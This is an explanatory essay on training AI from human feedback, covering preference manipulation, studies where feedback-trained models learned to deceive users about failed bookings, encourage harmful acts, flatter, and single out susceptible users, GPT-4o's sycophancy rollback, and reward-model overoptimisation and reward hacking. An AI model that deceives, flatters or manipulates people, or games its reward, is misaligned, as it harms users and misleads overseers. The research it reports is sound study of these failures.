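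We can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob is right. The table would be the same if Bob had hated piano practice until he took it up and then loved it, but many people would then side with the later Bob. Having the system track Bob's state of mind doesn't help either. Even if it predicted both Bobs' scores perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whose to use.

### Planning further ahead

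Influencing a person often brings the system a one-time loss but repeated gains. When Bob judges each day as it comes, showing him the theories loses 100 points over one day, breaks even over two, and produces a net gain over three or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states, where the change is permanent and chance plays no part. If the average daily reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, however large the initial loss. If changing Bob lost 10,000 points at first and then gained one point a day, the gains would make up for the loss after 10,000 days.

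Making systems short-sighted removes some of this influence but allows other kinds. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts. Besides the three in the table, four of them try to limit influence or settle the question in advance:

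- Counting only the next reaction allows clickbait and makes the system less useful.
- Judging by how the person would have changed without the system lets people develop, but not beyond what they would have managed alone. It would also still push Derek into poetry.
- Forbidding any departure from that natural course leaves doing nothing as the only option in most of the paper's examples.
- Choosing one version of the person as the correct one requires somebody to make that choice. As with Derek, serving that version can also turn the person into someone else.

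Under the eighth rule, the system acts only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it. This protects all of them, but in Bob's case it means the system can't act at all.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the developer knows every reward function and how the system's actions change them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having resolved the question.

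### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn harmful ways to please them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and built four settings with simulated users.

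| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
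| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings later if they go ahead and enjoy it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. Training then ran in rounds:

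1. The model being trained replied to a sample of the situations.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. The model trained on these labels with KTO, the method for single labelled answers, and the updated model started the next round.

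The original model behaved well except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. The method doesn't deliberately search for new strategies, but ordinary random variation between replies was enough to find them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

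The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included an open willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. This is weak evidence of deliberate manipulation, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

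Most of these results involve a milder kind of influence than Bob's conversion. Williams and colleagues call it *feedback gaming*, and they reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to someone's values. The therapy users, for example, wanted encouragement from the start, and the model learned to supply it. In the advice setting, the model did change what users did next and how they rated it afterwards, but only within a short conversation. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where influence should in theory bring more reward, but training became too unstable to show whether it did.

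### Singling out susceptible users

Many people wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those with independent-minded profiles rewarded good advice. Even when the susceptible group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to get the best ratings by encouraging harmful behaviour in that group and advising the others properly.

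The profiles made susceptible users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, with equal numbers of users in each group. When they removed the profiles and left only faint hints in the user's messages, the model had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. When both groups began with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another test, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to exploit this difference even faster than the word "gullible", perhaps because that word had made it behave more cautiously.

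Chatbots that remember past conversations have far more information about a user than a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary ratings created this one.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. Even when every user rewarded harmful replies, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. A general test is unlikely to catch this behaviour if it contains none of the cues that trigger it.

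### Safety data and a second model

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the models' scores on public safety tests, so the scores overstated how much safer the models had become in those conversations.

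The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, check conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers compared four versions of this check:

- a general instruction to identify harmful replies;
- a longer set of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed replies used as negative examples instead of being thrown away.

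Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it was consistently best, and the benefits of the harm score and negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This behaviour may be harder to detect than a false confirmation, which travellers discover as soon as they need the ticket.

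The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from borderline examples that the filter let through. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm.

### How realistic are the users?

The study had no real users. The researchers instructed language models to reward harmful replies in certain situations, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would do this. They also made the booking tool fail every time and made harmful choices turn out pleasantly. They acknowledge that both are unrealistic.

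In reply, Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority reacts in these ways, and that the 2% experiment supports this. They add that an experiment with real users would be costly and could be unethical, since it would mean deploying a model that might learn to encourage drug use or violence. They also point to Wen and colleagues' study, which found similar effects on real people when less was at stake.

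The models were small, but the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. The study doesn't settle whether much larger models with more thorough safety training would behave the same way. It is best read as showing that ratings from a small group can teach a model to treat that group badly.

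### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used ratings from real users in training its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it later withdrew. The company published two accounts of the update within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second gives more detail about training and testing.

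In the second account, OpenAI states as fact that it added the click signal and that sycophancy rose, but it is more tentative about how one led to the other. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the click signal.

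Adding a signal can reduce the main signal's influence even if the main signal's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points above a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points below it on clicks. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights or scores.

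Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

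The live trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people use the model. If a model has learned in training to win approval through flattery, those measures will tend to improve. The testers' impressions were more useful because the testers had their own idea of how the model should behave.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

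OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour, even if live trials looked good. It also admitted that people's growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, and promised to make that use a larger part of its safety work.

The first account includes a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if regular flattery makes people want more of it, long-term satisfaction would also reward that influence, as it does when Bob judges each day by the preferences he has that day.

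### Affirmation and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots affirm people and how this affects them. The study covers *social sycophancy*, the excessive approval of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. This is broader than agreeing with a false statement. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the chatbot contradicts them but still tells them what they may want to hear.

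The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deception or forging a signature.

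Another language model classified the replies. On average, the 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's charts plot the models' rates as differences from human rates of 39% on the advice requests and 0% on the Reddit posts. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and the user in 47% of the prompts describing a harmful act.

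The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned, although the results held up when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. The rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only about 29% of replies to the advice requests and 22% of those to the harmful statements took a clear side, so it endorsed fewer than half of all the harmful acts put to it.

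Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm users about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to avoid this. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much affirmation changed each rating, in points.

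| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, but they were still statistically clear. Participants' letters to the other person showed an effect in the same direction. Half of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. This may be because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

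Participants nevertheless preferred the replies that affirmed them. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. They also trusted it more, and often described it as objective, fair or honest. Neither a warm tone nor the label reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to repair the relationship. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, which suggests that telling users they are talking to a machine may not protect them.

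The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones and left out neutral replies, because the researchers found that people often took those as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, so the results can't show how much affirmation alone changed them. The experiments also measured people's immediate judgments and intentions, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

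Even so, real people gave higher ratings to replies that left them more convinced they were right. It is less clear whether the change in their views caused the higher ratings. People may just enjoy agreement, in which case the replies satisfied an existing preference and changed their judgment as a side effect. Training on these ratings would reinforce such replies in either case.

The participants' ratings didn't train any of the chatbots, so the experiments didn't test the full loop. Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but their data can't separate this from other causes. (The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had only two experiments with 1,604 people and gave the gap between models and humans as 50%, so older accounts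 quote different figures.)

### Sycophancy since GPT-4o

The *Science* paper's models include GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI also reports that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

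Outside researchers have found improvements too. A study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Digital Trends reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less prone to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs or make users rely on it too much. These studies support OpenAI's claim of improvement but don't confirm the two-thirds figure, because they measured different things.

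We can't tell from lower sycophancy whether OpenAI still trains on users' clicks. It could have reduced sycophancy by dropping the clicks, giving them less weight or adding a stronger signal against flattery. Other developers have been more open about using reactions, including Meta's team in 2026 with its chat characters. A user might give a thumbs-up or keep talking because a character had flattered them.

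## What happens when outputs are selected to score well

A learned target can fail even when people see everything a system did, judge it correctly and are not changed by it. Any reward model fitted to a limited number of reactions scores some outputs too high and others too low. The system picks outputs because they score well, so it finds the overrated ones far more often than it would by picking at random, and even rare errors can matter. *Selection pressure* is how hard a system searches for high scores, or trains towards them.

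### One bad answer in a thousand

The simplest way to apply selection pressure is *best-of-n sampling*. The system writes *n* answers to a request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the true values of a chatbot's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. A reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 answers exactly right, but gives 11 points to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average error is only 0.011 points, so it would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary answers. But if the chatbot generates n answers and the one with the highest score is selected, a worthless answer wins whenever there is one among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

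| Answers sampled | Chance that the user gets the bad answer | Average real value | Distance from the original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Some selection helps a great deal, and the results are best when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from around 30 samples. With 1,000 samples, users would be better off with an answer picked at random. The highest score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

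The last column measures how far selection has moved the system from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each output, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, then averages over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Sampling *n* answers makes an answer at the top of the ranking *n* times as likely, which gives the log n term. The second term corrects for the winner usually ranking slightly below the top. The formula assumes that the model has a huge number of possible answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values and shows that the real distance can level off while the formula's value keeps growing. With only ten equally likely answers, the distance can never exceed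 log 10, or about 2.3.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the *winner's curse* in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one the reward model overestimated, and a large overestimate becomes more likely with more candidates.

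A reward model can also have large errors that do no harm, as long as they don't favour particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every score. Even a constant of 5 points, hundreds of times the average error in the example above, leaves the ranking unchanged.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the real value under best-of-n changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

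### Low average error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study this problem for reward learning in general. They say there is an *error-regret mismatch* when a reward model has low average error on its training data but leads to a policy with high regret. They scale regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

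They define a mix of cases in the training data as safe if every reward model with an average error below some tolerance, ε, leads to a policy with regret below some limit, L. The average weights each case by how common it is in the data.

They show that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if every possible action in every possible situation has some chance of appearing in the data. A reward model with almost no average error must then be nearly right in every case, including rare ones.

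The permitted error can be extremely small, because it shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case. If the rarest answer to a single question makes up a millionth of the data, and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, then by the paper's formula the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the whole range of rewards. The formula is stricter than necessary, but only by a factor of about 1.4. In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri writes that training a reward model to the required accuracy could take an infeasibly long time.

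The negative result holds for a fixed error tolerance ε, such as a developer would set in practice. It applies when some policy has high regret and its behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. A reward model could then give this behaviour the top score and be right about everything else, and its average error would still be below ε. A policy trained on that reward model would adopt the bad behaviour.

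Fluri's summary illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from examples to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But harmful answers can be written in many ways, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training examples look like that, so the reward model could score such answers highly without noticeably lowering its measured accuracy. If the chatbot produces such answers during training, the high scores will teach it to keep giving them.

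Adding cat-emoji examples to the data would fix that case but not the general problem. If ε is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that never overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues prove that no mix of training data is then safe. They also derive an exact test of whether a given mix is safe when nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Using it requires knowing people's true preferences, so it works only in toy examples.

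These worst-case results all show that a bad reward model could pass the accuracy test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often do better than the worst case, and Fluri's summary calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results do establish that a developer can't infer safety from average accuracy alone.

### The rise and fall of the true score

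Measuring how selection affects the real value of outputs requires judgments at many levels of selection pressure, and human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true preferences. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked how the large model scored the results.

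The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. Two formulas fitted the true score well, with *d* as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how quickly selection raises the true score at first, and β how quickly that benefit declines. Each method has its own α and β. As an invented example, let α be 1 and β be 0.2 for best-of-n. The true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero when *d* is 5. Halving β would double both the peak score and the value of *d* at which it occurs.

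Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so a larger reward model allowed more selection before the true score began to fall. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

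Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of quality and vary as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points above average in quality. More selection then raises quality by half as much as it raises the scores, but it still raises quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length is no longer useful. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

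The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a larger one, but not the gap between the larger one and what people want, which includes cases where labelers choose an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

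Larger reward models, more data and new training methods have delayed the fall or made it gentler, but they haven't removed it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. That score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range.

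They also derive this pattern from a simple model in which the qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. Each comparison covers at most two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M. The best of many such draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which limits the benefit of more data in the same way. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern also held when noise in the stand-in's choices reversed a third of the labels.

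In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two outputs and picks the better one. They used these reward models to train policies to write stories. In place of people, they used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, which agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

Larger judges helped. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a judge of the same size with one of 14 billion raised the policy's peak Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 79% of comparisons.

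More accurate judges did not always train better policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the stand-in more often on a fixed set of stories, at every size tested. But the policy trained by the direct judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

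This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' theory, since accuracy on fixed examples is weak evidence of accuracy on the outputs that a policy will find later. But the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The stand-in also answers directly, which may have favoured the direct judges. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the direct judges' policies only 42 times, close to an even split. Stories also received high ratings despite an obvious fault. In one of the direct judges' runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

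Both of these studies use a model as the measure of truth. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters answered each question up to 512 times, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a harder and more varied set, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The models were small, and reward models built for mathematics might do better, but the decline is in actual accuracy and doesn't depend on which model is chosen to measure truth.

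Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

### Staying close to the starting policy

One standard remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. Training then maximises

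average learned score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting policy is usually a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and the reward model's training data often comes from it. Staying close therefore keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model has some basis for scoring.

The penalty discourages outputs that were rare under the starting policy, but a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it. The policy that maximises the formula gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the starting policy gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 1 point above all the others, its probability rises to about 2%, and if the mistake is 2 points, to 99.8%. In the reward model's training data,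 a 2-point error on such a rare answer would add about two millionths of a point to the average error.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a policy better than the starting one if the data covers every case and the starting policy leaves room for improvement even after allowing for the penalty. But they also prove that, for any fixed accuracy, the resulting policy can still have high regret if every request has some bad answer that the starting policy is unlikely enough to give. Fluri argues in a summary that language models probably meet this condition, since they give most possible answers a tiny probability.

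The penalty can also lower quality, because it discourages unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had no higher true score than those trained without it, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest produced the best stories by the stand-in's ratings, with a peak of 1,122 against 357 for the strongest. By that measure, the penalty was preventing real gains as well as failures.

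Choosing the right strength requires knowing roughly where the true score peaks, which the learned scores don't show. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the peak, but it needs a sample of outputs whose true scores are known. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify increasing the KL distance by about 2.3, the same increase that comes from taking ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

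Yu and colleagues consider limits on the policy's overall distance too conservative and penalise individual answers instead. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it learned from, so they subtract the prediction error from the answer's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 samples.

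| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty also helped on the other two sets, which is encouraging because the small network had trained only on GSM8K questions. But on both sets, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores. The penalty helped mostly by reducing the influence of a reward model that was unreliable on those questions. It would be less useful where the best answer is unusual.

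### Collecting new reactions

The other standard remedy is to keep collecting human feedback. As the policy changes, it produces outputs that the reward model has no feedback on. New reactions to those outputs correct the scores that the policy is currently exploiting.

The Pong agent that kept the same rally going endlessly shows what can happen without new reactions. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of its training. A program made the comparisons from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the real goal. An agent loses most of its points early in training, so clips of that play contain plenty of information about avoiding losses but much less about winning, which the agent rarely did.

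Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, a policy that moves a distance of 4 in one round reaches a true score of 4 × (1 − 0.5 × log 4), or about 1.2. If the developer instead stops after every unit of distance and trains a new reward model on new reactions, each of the four rounds adds 1 point, for a total of 4.

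| Rounds of new feedback | True score at a total distance of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 5.4 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time.

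The main expense is paying for people's time. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the $25 spent on computing. To reduce the burden, they asked for comparisons less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the total number of steps doubled. Each round of comparisons costs more when people have to read long answers.

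Collecting new reactions also corrects only the mistakes people can recognise. If an output scores well because it manipulates the people judging it, another round of their feedback will confirm the high score.

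## Why narrow use might be safe and open-ended use might not

A learned target can be wrong about many things and still cause little trouble, provided the system rarely acts on the errors or people can repair the damage. The case for narrow use rests on five conditions, each of which limits a failure described so far:

- The requests resemble those that people reacted to during training, so the reward model seldom has to extrapolate.
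- People can tell whether a result is good, so their reactions contain the right information.
- Mistakes are cheap and reversible, so people can correct them before they add up.
- The outputs don't change the people who judge them, so approval keeps its meaning.
- Selection pressure is modest, so the system seldom finds the outputs that the reward model overrates.

All five are matters of degree, and one can partly make up for another. An unfamiliar request matters less if a mistake wastes only a minute. But even a mistake that is quick to fix will go uncorrected if people can't recognise it.

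### Scheduling meetings

Suppose an assistant arranges about twenty meetings a week for an office worker. It proposes a time, and the worker accepts it, changes it or complains.

Next week's requests will look much like last week's. The worker can see when and where each meeting is, and learns within days if the time was bad. Moving a meeting takes a few minutes and may annoy someone. The worker's idea of a convenient time hardly depends on the assistant, although people get used to things like free Friday afternoons. The assistant also has few options to choose from. If one option in a thousand is badly overrated, as in the earlier best-of-n example, there is about a 3% chance that thirty free slots include one.

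This assistant meets all five conditions fairly well, but small changes to its job could alter that. If it can also write to the people it invites, it might learn to pressure them into accepting, because the data include only the worker's reactions and not the invitees' annoyance. Some unusual requests also look routine. Finding half an hour to tell an employee that they are losing their job takes the same calendar search as any other meeting, but a bad choice of time can't be undone.

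### Running a charity for a year

Now suppose a small charity runs after-school reading classes on a $300,000 budget, and its trustees ask an AI assistant to manage the charity for a year. The assistant writes to donors, hires teachers and decides which classes to offer. Its developer trained it on people's reactions to single answers, including letters, budgets and plans.

Many of the individual tasks are familiar, but nobody has reacted to a whole year of the assistant's management. Some decisions also have no close precedent, such as whether to close a class for eight struggling children and open one for thirty others instead.

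The trustees can judge a letter by reading it. To judge the classes, they would have to know whether the children read better than they would have otherwise, which could take years. Meanwhile, they rely on the assistant's monthly reports. They can correct a clumsy letter, but may not be able to win back a good teacher or a donor who has lost trust in them.

The reports also influence what the trustees count as success. If every report opens with attendance figures, the trustees may start to judge the charity by attendance, and the assistant will then look better the more it raises attendance.

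Selection pressure is also higher in open-ended use. An assistant that chooses among ten options each month has a trillion possible plans for the year. It can ask people about only a handful of them, so it has to rank the rest by predicted score. Some of the plans will almost certainly be overrated, and a more capable planner is more likely to find them.

These problems make each other worse. Flattering reports hide weak results, so the trustees correct mistakes later, after the charity has spent more money on them. A human manager could mislead trustees in the same way, but trustees have long experience of how human managers fail and can use references, audits and the law to guard against those failures.

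### A narrow task that changes its users

A learned target can be unsafe even when the task is narrow. A feed-ranking system only puts posts in order, today's posts resemble yesterday's, and a bad one wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. Even so, the system can change the people whose clicks it learns from. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the platform's algorithm had chosen.

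The audit measured feelings right after reading, so it doesn't show that the change lasted. But people return to a feed every day for years, and even a small lasting effect could build up. Selection pressure is also high, because the system picks a few posts out of thousands, and the company keeps whichever version of the algorithm holds people's attention best.

Most training methods treat preferences as fixed and independent of other people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that these assumptions are reasonable if a system deals with someone briefly and the exchange has little to do with the rest of their social life. They go wrong for a feed, which meets neither condition, however narrow its task is.

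### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano, the backflip paper's lead author, also wrote *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the reference site Arbital. It distinguishes two aims for a system that learns what people want. The ambitious aim is to learn a person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, the system could go on pursuing their goals. It might also take steps the person would never have chosen, because it calculates that those steps lead to what the person really wants.

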